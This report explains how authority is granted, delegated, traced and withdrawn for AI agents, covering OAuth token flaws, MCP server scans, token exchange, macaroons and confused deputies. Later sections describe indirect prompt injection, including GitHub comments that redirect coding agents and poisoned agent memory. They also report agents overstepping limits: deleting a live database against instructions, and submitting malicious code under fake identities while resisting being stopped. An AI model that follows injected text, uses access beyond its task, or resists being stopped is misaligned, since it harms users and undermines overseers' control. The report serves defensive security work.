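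*Back to the Future*, a 2025 talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues at the Black Hat security conference, reported the same weakness and three others in commercial platforms for building agents. These platforms run a shared token manager, which stores OAuth tokens so that agent developers don't have to. Every stored token belongs to a "connection", a combination of one tool, one agent and one user. The OAuth standards don't cover this division of work between an agent and a token manager, so each vendor designed its own. Luo and colleagues found 16 instances in which an attacker could get a token or code out of its connection.

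| Failure | Whose consent served whom | Fix | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session fixation | One user starts a connection, another is tricked into completing it, and the first gets access to the second's account | Check that the same user starts and finishes | 5 |
| Open redirect | A user's code goes to an address that an attacker chose | Require an exact match with the registered address | 2 |
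| Client ID confusion | Consent for one agent counts for every agent that shares its client ID | Give each agent its own client ID | 3 |
| Cross-agent account takeover | A code meant for one agent's tool goes to a tool belonging to another agent | Give each tool of each agent its own redirect address, and check it when the code arrives | 6 |

The fix for the first failure can lead to the second. To confirm that the same user started and finished, the token manager sends the browser to the agent after consent, and the agent reports who is logged in. This redirect adds another address that an attacker can try to change. The check is also hard to do in chat apps. An agent inside Facebook Messenger, for example, has no web page for the browser to return to. Microsoft's Copilot Studio has users copy a PIN into the chat instead. Luo and colleagues treat a version that phishing can't defeat as a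 long-term goal.

Copilot Studio was also vulnerable to the fourth failure. After a victim clicked one link, an attacker could log in to a company's agent as that person, even though the company had restricted the agent to its own staff. Microsoft has fixed this, but at the time of the talk some other vendors had not fixed theirs.

### How deployed servers authenticate

The best figures on practice come from a scan of remote MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026. They took 28,715 addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each an opening MCP message and kept the 7,973 that responded properly. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication, 29.00% used a static token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

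A server that only reports the weather may not need a login. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, intended for internal use, and anyone who connected could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Using OAuth didn't guarantee a sound grant either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one. In 114 of them, an anonymous program could register any redirect address, which can let an attacker receive a victim's authorization code. 81 servers didn't enforce PKCE properly, either letting the host leave it out or accepting the "plain" variant. In 72, the consent page didn't show the redirect address.

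These 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the scan, and they are not a random sample. All of them supported dynamic client registration, the feature behind the most common flaw, and the selection excluded 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well be better protected. The tests also came before the July rules. The finding that every tested server had a flaw is strong evidence that these mistakes are common, but it is a poor estimate of their rate across all servers.

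*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports another scan in July, which gathered addresses from eleven sources and tested 414 servers. Of these, 91.8% lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the earlier scan. The two scans used different samples and methods, so the difference is not evidence that OAuth use fell. The 91.8% also includes servers that use static keys, so not all of them were unprotected. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round were gone three days later, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments. Neither scan covered servers inside a company's own network, where Mara's would probably be.

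### What a scope cannot express

Even if the company avoids all these flaws, the token omits most of the specifics of Mara's request. She wanted a summary of November's supplier invoices, but the closest available scope, `mail.read`, covers her whole mailbox, including a letter from the personnel department. Scopes also don't specify the recipient or the purpose. `mail.send` allows the agent to email a stranger as well as the supplier, and `mail.read` allows it to collect the supplier's bank details for someone else as well as add up totals.

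Developers can define narrower scopes. A mail service could offer one for messages labelled as invoices, which would keep the assistant from reading the personnel letter as long as the labels were right. But a scope has to be defined before anyone can request it, so there could not be one for the fourteen messages that the assistant found five minutes ago. Narrower scopes also lengthen consent screens, and the MCP guidance warns that users turn down requests that list too many scopes.

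Broad scopes caused less trouble when programs behaved predictably. A travel app with permission to read mail might search for flight bookings in the same way every day, so a user who trusted the app had a fair idea of how it would use that permission. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent can act differently on the same input, so proof of which agent is calling can't guarantee what it will do. They also find that OAuth has no way to match scopes to an agent's capabilities.

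A tool server can add rules of its own, and the MCP guidance lists relying on scopes alone as a mistake. Mara's employer could set the mail tool server to block all mail to addresses outside the company, even when the token allows it. That would stop an invoice from going to a stranger, but also the reply to the supplier. To block one and allow the other, the server would need information about the task.

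Mara's access also isn't tied to the end of the task. Her token expires at 11:30 whether the assistant finishes the summary at 10:45 or is still working at noon, and a refresh token can extend the access well beyond that. OAuth records her consent once, when she gives it. Dissanayaka notes that the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways she didn't expect, and relies on the agent's own software to check that she still wants the action.

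## How authority passes between agents, and how it is traced and withdrawn

So far Mara's assistant has done all the work itself. Suppose her employer now splits the job, and the assistant becomes a coordinating agent that passes the question about November's supplier invoices to a finance agent. The finance agent calls the finance tool server, which queries the finance database. Each handover is a hop, and at each hop the receiver needs evidence that it may carry out the sender's request.

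The simplest arrangement gives every program its own account. The programs don't share Mara's credentials, but they also don't pass on her identity, so the database applies the permissions of the shared "finance tool" role instead of hers. The finance agent would then be a confused deputy, because Mara could get salary figures she has no right to see even though every program stayed within its own permissions.

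The programs could instead forward the token that the assistant obtained when Mara gave her consent. This preserves her identity, but the token lists the assistant as the client no matter which program presents it, so it doesn't show that the finance agent used it. Every program that handles the token can also do everything the token allows. Forwarding conflicts with the audience check too, because a token issued for one tool server should be rejected by another. Forwarding would therefore require a token that several services accept. Kasselman and colleagues describe how an attacker could find a forwarded token in a log file or crash dump and use it for a new request, perhaps with a larger payment amount.

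### Whether agents ask who wants the information

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested whether a capable agent would notice that the requester's identity is missing and ask about it. In their simulated company, an employee with few privileges asks an office assistant an ordinary planning question. The assistant can only search a public directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent for personnel, finance or security. The specialist can read the full record, including four fields that the employee may not see. It also has a tool for questioning the assistant, and the replies include the employee's verified identity and permitted fields.

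Ma and colleagues deliberately made the rest of the set-up lax. The request did not include the employee's identity, nothing filtered the fields, and the restricted information was relevant to the question. The specialist's instructions favoured complete answers and trust in internal colleagues. They tested each of ten models nine times in this set-up.

Another language model, acting as judge, found that restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs. Every model let some through at least once, and four did so in all nine of their runs. Specialists used the question tool in only six runs, always after reading the record, to ask about details such as which fiscal year applied. None asked who the requester was, and although the replies told them anyway, no specialist acted on that information. The tool's description presented it only as a way to ask the assistant a question,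 which may partly explain why no specialist used it to check permissions.

The assistant did little to stop the leaks, relaying 70 of the 73 disclosures it received. In the 30 personnel runs, the specialists never revealed pay, but they revealed performance ratings in 21. They seem to have followed a general sense of what is private, which is a poor substitute for checking what this employee may see.

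Exact matching against marked text in the records found only 32 of the 70 leaks, because the models often paraphrased. A search for listed phrases found 64 of them and flagged none of the other 20 runs, so the judge's count is probably about right. That count can't be used to estimate how often deployed systems leak, because the experiment left out many safeguards.

Ma and colleagues then attached the employee's verified identity and a list of permitted fields to each handover, and had software check both before the specialist started. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted information reached the employee. All 20 also counted as completing the task, but any answer with at least one task-related keyword counted, so the retest doesn't show whether the answers remained useful.

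### Impersonation and delegation in token exchange

For such a repair to work between real services, agents must not be able to forge the requester's identity. OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), an IETF standard from 2020, lets a program trade a token it holds for a new one that suits the next hop. The finance agent sends the authorisation server two tokens. The subject token, which came from the assistant, identifies Mara as the person the request is for. The actor token identifies the finance agent itself. The request can also name the service the agent wants to call and the scope it needs. If the authorisation server agrees, it issues the new token.

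The result can be impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only Mara, and the tool server can't distinguish the finance agent from her. With delegation, the token keeps them apart, with Mara as the subject and the agent as an actor working for her. If the assistant also made an exchange before calling the finance agent, the tool server might receive this:

```json
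{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "mara",
  "aud": "finance-tool-server",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp": 1796035800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "office-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field names the current actor, the finance agent, and the `act` field nested inside it names the previous one, the assistant. If the tool server exchanged this token to call another service, the server's name would go in the outer field and the other two names would each move one level down.

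| Arrangement | Whom the tool server can identify | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Each program uses its own account | The finance agent | Mara and the assistant |
| Programs forward the token | Mara and the assistant | The finance agent |
| Exchange with impersonation | Mara | Both agents |
| Exchange with delegation | Mara and both agents | No identities, if every hop makes an exchange |

The authorisation server signs the whole token, so no agent can edit the chain of actors in the `act` field. Under the standard, the receiving service is supposed to base its decision on the top-level fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The tool server may refuse the finance agent, but it isn't supposed to refuse because the request came through the assistant. The chain records only handoffs made through a token exchange, so if the finance agent lets a helper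 program use its token, the helper doesn't appear.

Naming the actors also doesn't limit what they may do. Nor does another field that a token can include, `may_act`, which names a party allowed to become its actor. The finance agent's authority depends on what it requests and on the authorisation server's policy. A carelessly configured server could record the chain accurately and still give every agent in it all of Mara's access to the finance system.

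If Mara's consent covers an application that runs many agents, the token names only the application, so the chain may be incomplete from the start. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed naming the agent in the first request for consent, through a field called `requested_actor`. The agent would then prove its identity with an `actor_token` when the application redeemed the authorisation code, and the access token would record the chain from user to application to agent. This individual proposal to the IETF expired in February 2026, six months after its last revision.

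### Transaction tokens

A tool server may consist of many small programs that call one another. If they pass the access token along, a leak from any of them exposes a token that also works for other requests. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token on arrival for a transaction token that covers only one transaction. The issuer includes in this new token the identities involved, a unique transaction identifier and details such as the caller's network address or a payment amount.

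If someone stole the transaction token for a €400 payment Mara had requested, they couldn't use it to pay €4,000, provided the program making the payment compared the two amounts. They also couldn't present it elsewhere as an access token, and it would soon expire.

Transaction tokens are for calls inside one tool, agent or service. To call another, a program exchanges its transaction token for a new access token. Unlike forwarding a token, this exchange adds requests to the authorisation server and code to maintain.

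### Narrowing authority with macaroons

With token exchange, an agent has to ask the authorisation server for a narrower token. Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014, a kind of capability token that any holder can narrow without asking anyone. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, call this property "a natural fit for delegation chains".

Macaroons use a keyed hash, HMAC, which turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can calculate the code for a new message without the key, or work out the key from the code. Suppose the mail service keeps a secret key `K` and issues the assistant a macaroon for Mara's mailbox. The assistant wants the finance agent to read the fourteen invoice emails it found and nothing else, so it adds two restrictions:

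```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "macaroon 5127: Mara's mailbox")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "read only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "only these 14 messages")
```

Each signature is a hash of the new restriction, keyed by the previous signature. The mail service calculated `s0`, and the assistant calculated the other two. The assistant sends the finance agent the identifier, both restrictions and `s2`, but keeps `s0` and `s1`. When the finance agent asks for an email, the mail service recalculates the chain from `K` and compares the result with `s2`. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

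The finance agent can add "until 10:50" because it has `s2`, the key for the next step. To remove "only these 14 messages", it would have to present `s1`, which it never received and can't derive from `s2`. Changing "read only" would also fail, because every later signature depends on it. Adding "all messages" would have no effect, since the original restriction would still apply.

Unlike a scope, a restriction doesn't have to be defined in advance, so the assistant can write one for messages it has just found, as long as the mail service can interpret it. A service must refuse any request with a restriction it doesn't understand, because otherwise the restriction would not be enforced.

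The assistant still holds the broader macaroon, and anyone who steals that copy avoids the restrictions. The chain of hashes doesn't record who added each restriction. Any program that verifies a macaroon needs `K` and could use it to create new ones, so verification usually has to stay with the issuer. Biscuit, a later format, avoids this problem by using public-key signatures. If the assistant's model chooses the restrictions and a hidden instruction has misled it, the finance agent may receive more access than the task requires, though never more than the assistant had.

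### What agent frameworks provide

Dantuluri and Sundi require that an agent in a multi-agent system never exceed the authority it received, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. They derive eight requirements from this standard, including a record that leads back to a person, authority that narrows each time it is delegated, tokens that work only for their intended holder, and permission checks outside the model.

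They compared these requirements with the defaults of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used frameworks for building agents, and with the MCP authorisation rules of July 2026. By default, the three frameworks met none of the eight requirements. MCP fully met one, short-lived tokens, and partly met several others, but it had no way to narrow authority as it passed from one agent to the next. None of nine existing standards and token formats, including token exchange and macaroons, covered all eight requirements on its own.

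The evidence behind these ratings is uneven because Dantuluri and Sundi tested only LangGraph, with a script in place of a model. They inspected the code of the other two frameworks and read the MCP specification. Some ratings are also debatable, because two of their tables are inconsistent about MCP's support for key rotation, revocation and audit. The frameworks don't claim to be authorisation systems, so the ratings describe what a developer gets without adding anything. They don't show how many deployed agents lack these protections.

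As a remedy, they wrote a broker of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. It checks every call, and at each hop it issues a short-lived token that has narrower permissions and that only the receiving agent can use. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker takes over a sub-agent. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated company with a shared, unrestricted token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker.

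Both numbers follow largely from the design, since the shared token permits everything and the broker permits only what the sub-task lists. They illustrate that, with the broker, the possible damage depends on the size of the sub-task and doesn't grow as the company adds systems. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens, but random forgeries of a keyed hash have practically no chance of being accepted, so this test mainly checks for programming errors. Each authorisation took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, which is too short to include a trip across a network.

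Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a security product based on similar principles, and their tests used no live model. Writing the list of permitted actions may be the harder problem. In the simulation, each sub-task came with a list, but Mara's employer would have to derive one from a sentence such as "summarise this month's supplier invoices". A list that is too short would block legitimate work.

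### Tracing an action to a person

Suppose an auditor finds that someone read suppliers' bank details at 10:47. If every program used its own account, the database log identifies the user only as "finance tool". To find the person behind the request, the auditor would have to match times across several logs, which becomes guesswork if ten people were using the finance agent that morning.

Kasselman and colleagues want operators to be able to reconstruct the whole chain from a person's delegation of authority to the final action. Their minimum record covers most of the entries below. This report adds the link to the original grant, because without it an investigator may know whose authority the agent used but not when or how that person gave it.

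| Log entry | In Mara's case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| User | Mara, according to the signed token | Whose authority the agents used |
| Actors | The finance agent, called by the assistant | Which programs took part |
| Grant | An identifier for Mara's consent | When she delegated access, and on what terms |
| Request identifier | The same value in every program's log | Which entries belong together |
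| Action and decision | A query on supplier records at 10:47, allowed | What happened |
| Risk and revocation | Access withdrawn at 11:05 after an alert | Why access changed |

The user and actors recorded in the logs must come from tokens that the service has verified, because a name that the model wrote into a request is not proof of identity. Any tampering with the logs must also be detectable. The logs should contain a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself, so that someone who steals them can't use the tokens.

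A complete log can also be misleading. Fisher and Galluzzo (2026), in *Why Agentic AI Needs a Strong Identity Foundation*, warn that people often let agents use their logins, or run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. The log then attributes every action to the person, who can't prove that an agent took it. A person who did something improper can also blame the agent. This weakens non-repudiation, the property that someone who authorised an action can't credibly deny it later.

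South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that the user sign the delegation. One token identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a third, the delegation token, refers to both and sets out the delegation's limits and expiry. The receiving service can then check the user's own signature instead of relying on the authorisation server to vouch for the delegation, as it does under RFC 8693. Every user would need a signing key, and services would have to add support for the new token.

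To set the limits, a language model would turn the user's plain-language instructions into formal rules for the user to review. South and colleagues would base these rules on resources more than tasks, because ordinary software can reliably make a folder read-only but can't easily tell whether an action belongs to "draft a financial report". They left testing the translation to later work. The translation's quality matters for both safety and non-repudiation, because a signature is weak evidence of intent if the user didn't understand the rules.

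### Withdrawing access from a running agent

Suppose that at 10:46 an administrator sees the finance agent behaving strangely and cancels Mara's grant. The agent already has the token shown above, which expires at 10:50. The tool server verifies the signature itself, without contacting the authorisation server, so it continues to accept the token for four more minutes. RFC 8693 doesn't prevent this, because it treats an exchange as a one-off event and leaves passing a revocation on to the new token outside its scope.

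Short token lifetimes limit the delay, and Kasselman and colleagues consider them an alternative to explicit revocation. This works only if the authorisation server also stops issuing replacements. Otherwise the agent fetches another token at 10:50. A tool server that needs a faster cut-off can check the token with the authorisation server on every call, though this adds a request each time. The broker by Dantuluri and Sundi also checks for revocation on every call, and rejects any token that descends from a revoked one.

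The authorisation server can also use the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, a standard for exchanging security notices, to tell other services that a session has ended or that an account has become riskier. Kasselman and colleagues require services that receive such a notice to stop relying on old tokens and stored decisions "without undue delay". But they make subscribing optional, and a tool server that hasn't subscribed won't receive the notices.

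Cancelling a token makes the next call that uses it fail, but it doesn't stop the agent. The host keeps running the model, which may try another tool with a different credential. The invoices the model has read are still in its context, and perhaps in the assistant's. To halt the work, the administrator also has to stop the host and any sub-agents it started.

### Between organisations

Inside one company, a single authorisation server can issue every token in the chain. But suppose the finance agent asks a supplier's system for a copy of a missing invoice. The supplier has its own authorisation server and no reason to accept tokens from Mara's employer. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a further exchange, in which the finance agent gets a signed grant from its own authorisation server and presents it to the supplier's server, which then issues a token under the supplier's rules.

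This requires the supplier's server to trust the employer's. Companies often have such an arrangement with the online services they buy, because those services already rely on the company login. Companies with no existing relationship have to set it up. Even then, a revocation reaches the supplier only if the supplier has agreed to receive notices, and each company holds only its own part of the log. A full chain of actors would help an investigator, but it would also reveal to the supplier which employee made the request and how the company organises its agents. Kasselman and colleagues therefore want companies to share only the information needed for the access decision.

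Consumers' agents are even harder to identify. Fisher and Galluzzo note that a shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if the agent uses the customer's password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is exploring ways to give agents credentials tied to their users, but this work is at an early stage.

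*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlines a project by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask how to handle delegation, how to set least privilege when nobody can predict an agent's actions, and how to tie those actions to a person's authorisation. They plan to produce a practical guide with a working example. The first phase covers only these easier cases and excludes outside agents from untrusted sources.

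NIST has since published several related documents. Fisher and Galluzzo's August post drew on the public comments. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. These are not specific to agents, but *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reported that they cover how tokens are issued, verified and revoked in federal cloud systems. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. In November *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), still listed the agent project as "Soliciting Comments".

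Standards for the harder cases are still competing. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) found two independent proposals for agent authorisation, both called AAuth. Rosenberg and White's would extend OAuth, and Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. Meanwhile, the IETF's workload identity group is developing the approach of Kasselman and colleagues, which combines existing standards. A supplier that wants to accept requests from other companies' agents can't yet count on those companies choosing the same standard.

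## How valid credentials come to be used for unauthorised ends

Even if Mara's employer ensures that every agent proves its identity, every token names Mara and the logs record each hop, her agents can still use valid credentials for things that no authorised person has approved. Ordinary programs had this problem long before language models existed.

### Hardy's compiler

The standard example comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, an operating-system designer. He tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler also counted which language features people used and wrote the counts to a statistics file in the same directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.

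The compiler could also write debugging output to a file that the user named. One user learned that Tymshare's billing records were in a file called BILL in SYSX, and gave that name as the destination. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user could not have written to BILL directly, yet nobody had stolen a password and the operating system had applied its rules correctly. The debugging code was also correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traces the fault to the later decision to let the compiler write to its own directory. To notice the danger at the time, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

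The obvious repairs don't work. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but that would leave SYSX's other sensitive files exposed, along with any added later. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user who started it and some from its own permission to write to SYSX, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority applied to which file.

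Tymshare first let programs "switch hats" by stating whose authority they were using for a request. This would have protected BILL, but some programs soon needed more than two hats, and things other than files also needed protecting. An agent that can present either a token for Mara or one for its own account has a similar problem, because it has to pick the right one each time.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which both name a resource and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to BILL would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

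### The formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, express the problem as a condition on permissions. They write `R` for the set of all permissions, so that `(a, b) ∈ R` means that `a` may access `b`. An agent is a confused deputy when three things hold:

```
(user, target)  ∉ R
(agent, target) ∈ R
the agent accesses the target to carry out the user's request
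```

In Hardy's story, the compiler plays the agent's role and the file BILL is the target. Siu and colleagues give the example of an employee who has logged in properly and asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee is not allowed to see the personnel database, but the agent has access to it for administrative work. The agent uses its own permissions when it should use the employee's.

A service can check the first line only if it can identify the user, so a database that records every caller as "finance tool" can check only the second.

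The condition is part of a broader, four-part definition of a secure action. The agent must still be working on a task that the user was allowed to set, and the action must serve that task. The instruction behind the action must come from an authenticated source, with an exception for outside text that helps with the task. Data may move only where `R` permits.

Siu and colleagues classify the confused deputy as a failure to check the source of an instruction. Their formula doesn't quite support this, because its only test of the source is whether it has logged in, and the employee had. The last part of the formula catches the salary request, because the employee may not access the database the request is sent to. To stop such a request, a check would have to compare the employee's permissions with the target, not just confirm who gave the instruction.

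### Borrowed access

Hardy's user had to know the exact name of a file, but someone who wants to exploit an agent's access can ask for the information in ordinary words and leave the model to find the right table.

A person may use the agent's extra access without intending to. If Mara asks the finance agent why staff costs rose in November, the agent may answer from a salary table that its account can read and hers can't, because nothing checks whether she is allowed to read it. In most runs of the experiment by Ma and colleagues, an ordinary planning question was enough to cause this.

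### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, Mara asks for something she is entitled to, but text written by someone else changes what the agent does. That text can be in anything the agent retrieves. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) gives documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as examples.

infosecge's *Comment and Control*, a post on a security blog, describes a case involving three coding agents. Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University found that comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, could redirect agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub itself. One family of comments worked on all three, using only GitHub's ordinary features. Reading what people write on GitHub is part of these agents' job. The systems around them didn't check whether the person who wrote a comment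 had any right to direct the agent.

The weakness extends beyond coding tools. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets ranged from a browser agent to the memory that agents keep between tasks, and Constantin traced all four attacks to the same flaw.

Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection by two conditions that must both hold:

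```
a source of the instruction ∉ authenticated sources
the action does not serve the user's task
```

The second condition is needed because agents often should follow instructions written by strangers. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the agent has to accept the instruction to bake at 350°F. Mara's assistant needs to use the payment deadline on a supplier's invoice. An agent that ignored every instruction in an email would be useless for much office work.

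However, it can be hard to decide whether an action serves the task. In another example from Siu and colleagues, a recipe site contains text telling a shopping agent which of the user's stored payment cards to use. Buying the ingredients serves the task, but they call this a violation because only the user should choose the card. Yet their formula would classify the purchase as secure, since it allows outside instructions whenever the action serves the task.

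Businesses face a version of this problem with forged invoices. Suppose Mara asks the assistant to pay a supplier, and a forged invoice gives new bank details. Paying the supplier is what she requested, so a check on the tool alone would not catch the forgery. The check also has to cover the account number and whether it came from someone entitled to supply it.

If Mara counts as the user, this doesn't meet the formal condition for a confused deputy, because she is allowed to read her own mail and pay suppliers. It fits better if the email's sender counts as the user, because the sender has no access to her accounts but the assistant does, and it carries out the sender's wishes. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses the authority of the person who set the task to act on content returned by a tool. They point out that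 the agent needs permission to read an inbox, but anyone who knows the address can put text in it.

The effect can also be delayed. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that reads a malicious document stating that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights. The agent saves this claim to its memory. Days later, Alice asks for data from a restricted database, and the agent gives her access because of the saved claim. Alice may know nothing about the document, and a log of that day's work would show only a request from a genuine employee.

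### Overreach without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its task without anyone trying to mislead it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the application's live database, although he had told it to make no more changes. He later recovered the data, and Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Until then, the agent had access to both, so only Lemkin's instruction protected the live data.

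Anthropic has described similar incidents inside the company. According to Penligent, a security vendor, an agent deleted branches of a shared code repository because the model had misjudged the scope of its task. In another case an agent uploaded a GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third it tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributed these actions to overeagerness, not hostility. Asking users for permission is a weak safeguard, because Anthropic found that they approve 93% of permission prompts.

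The incidents show that agents overreach in ordinary work. They can't be used to calculate how often this happens, because nobody has published a count of comparable tasks in which the agent stayed within bounds.

Siu and colleagues distinguish capability misuse from task drift. In capability misuse, the agent stays on its task but takes a step the task doesn't call for, as when a cooking assistant asked for recipe ideas looks up the user's medical records. In task drift, the agent's work as a whole moves away from the task, as when the assistant sets out to order ingredients and starts shopping for a frying pan that the recipe recommends. Some problems appear only across several steps. An agent might copy a sensitive file into a shared folder for a good reason and, much later, open the folder to everyone for another good reason, exposing the file.

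Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project under fake identities during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, and the model resisted stopping the attack in further tests, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026).

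Results can differ sharply between models and between tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports this alongside outside evaluations, also described by OpenAI, in which Astra created fake identities and tried to slip malicious code into simulated software projects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

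### Why authentication succeeds each time

In all of these cases the service received a genuine credential from the program entitled to hold it.

| | Who wants the action | What the service can confirm | What nobody checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed access | A user without permission | The agent may read this data | Whether the user may read it too |
| Indirect prompt injection | The author of something the agent read | The agent is acting for Mara, who has permission | Whose instruction the agent is following |
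| Overreach | Nobody | The agent has permission for this operation | Whether the operation belongs to the task |

In every row of the table, authentication works correctly and the token allows the operation, so neither authentication nor a scope check prevents the misuse. Better passwords, shorter-lived tokens and stronger proof of the agent's identity would not change any of these outcomes.

Siu and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file. The call is identical whether the user requested a clean-up or the agent followed an instruction on a stranger's web page. They conclude that security depends on both the action and its context, so inspecting the action alone cannot establish whether it is secure.

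Web browsers have had a similar problem. A browser automatically attaches a user's login cookie to requests for a bank's website, even when a page on another site triggered the request. A malicious page could therefore make the browser request a payment, and the bank would treat the request as coming from the logged-in customer. One common fix is for the bank to put a secret value in its own forms and reject any request without it. The malicious page can't learn the value because browsers prevent one site's pages from reading another's. An agent's host attaches tokens to calls in much the same way, but no such barrier separates Mara's request from a stranger's email inside the model.

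### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

Other software can keep instructions and data apart. A program can send a database a query with blanks and supply the values separately, so the database never treats a value as a command. Processors can mark a region of memory as data and not run anything stored there. The database or processor enforces the separation whatever the data contain.

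A language model has no equivalent. The host joins the operator's instructions, Mara's request, the tool descriptions and the emails into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model processes the whole sequence in the same way. Developers add markers that show where each part begins, and they train models to prioritise some parts over others. This makes the model less likely to follow an instruction in an email, but it's a learned tendency, so the instruction can still influence what the model writes.

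The word "instruction" is also hard to define. Grammar is a poor guide, since "please pay by 30 November" has the form of an instruction but is simply a fact that Mara's assistant needs. Siu and colleagues define an instruction by its effect, as an input that caused an action. On that definition, nobody can identify the instructions in an email until the model has acted, and identifying them afterwards is an unsolved research problem. Existing methods for tracing a model's output to its input give only coarse results, and the model's own account may be a plausible explanation constructed after the fact. An email may also have influenced a decision without determining it.

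In August 2025 the security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Attacks have since become much less successful in some settings, but even a low success rate doesn't provide the database's kind of protection, which works however cleverly someone words the data.

### AgentDojo

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released AgentDojo, an influential early test of indirect prompt injection, in 2024. Its four simulated settings cover office work, a chat service, banking and travel booking. They contain 97 user tasks, such as finding an appointment or paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

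In each case, the agent works on the user's task with simulated tools, and one of the tools returns text containing the attacker's instruction. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see what happened, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement. AgentDojo has three main measures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack;
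- utility under attack, the share of cases in which it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

The measures of utility are necessary because an agent that refused to do anything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. In AgentDojo results cited by Siu and colleagues, a program that scanned incoming text for injections cut successful attacks by 86%, but much of what it blocked was harmless, and benign utility fell from 69.0% to 41.5%.

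Siu and colleagues also describe two general gaps in current benchmarks. The benchmarks usually clear the agent's memory between tasks, so they can't detect a stored note that causes harm days later. They also don't specify which sources have authority or where data may go, so they can measure whether a particular attack worked but not whether an action was authorised.

### How often injection succeeds

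Google's early results show how vulnerable an undefended model could be. In an email scenario, an automated attacker that kept refining its most promising attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.0 in 99.8% of cases and against Gemini 2.5 in 53.6%, according to SecurityWeek.

Several developers published lower figures in 2026, though they measured different things. VentureBeat took results for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and risks. A later VentureBeat article covered Opus 4.8, and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5. The figures for OpenAI's models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

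| Model | Test | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
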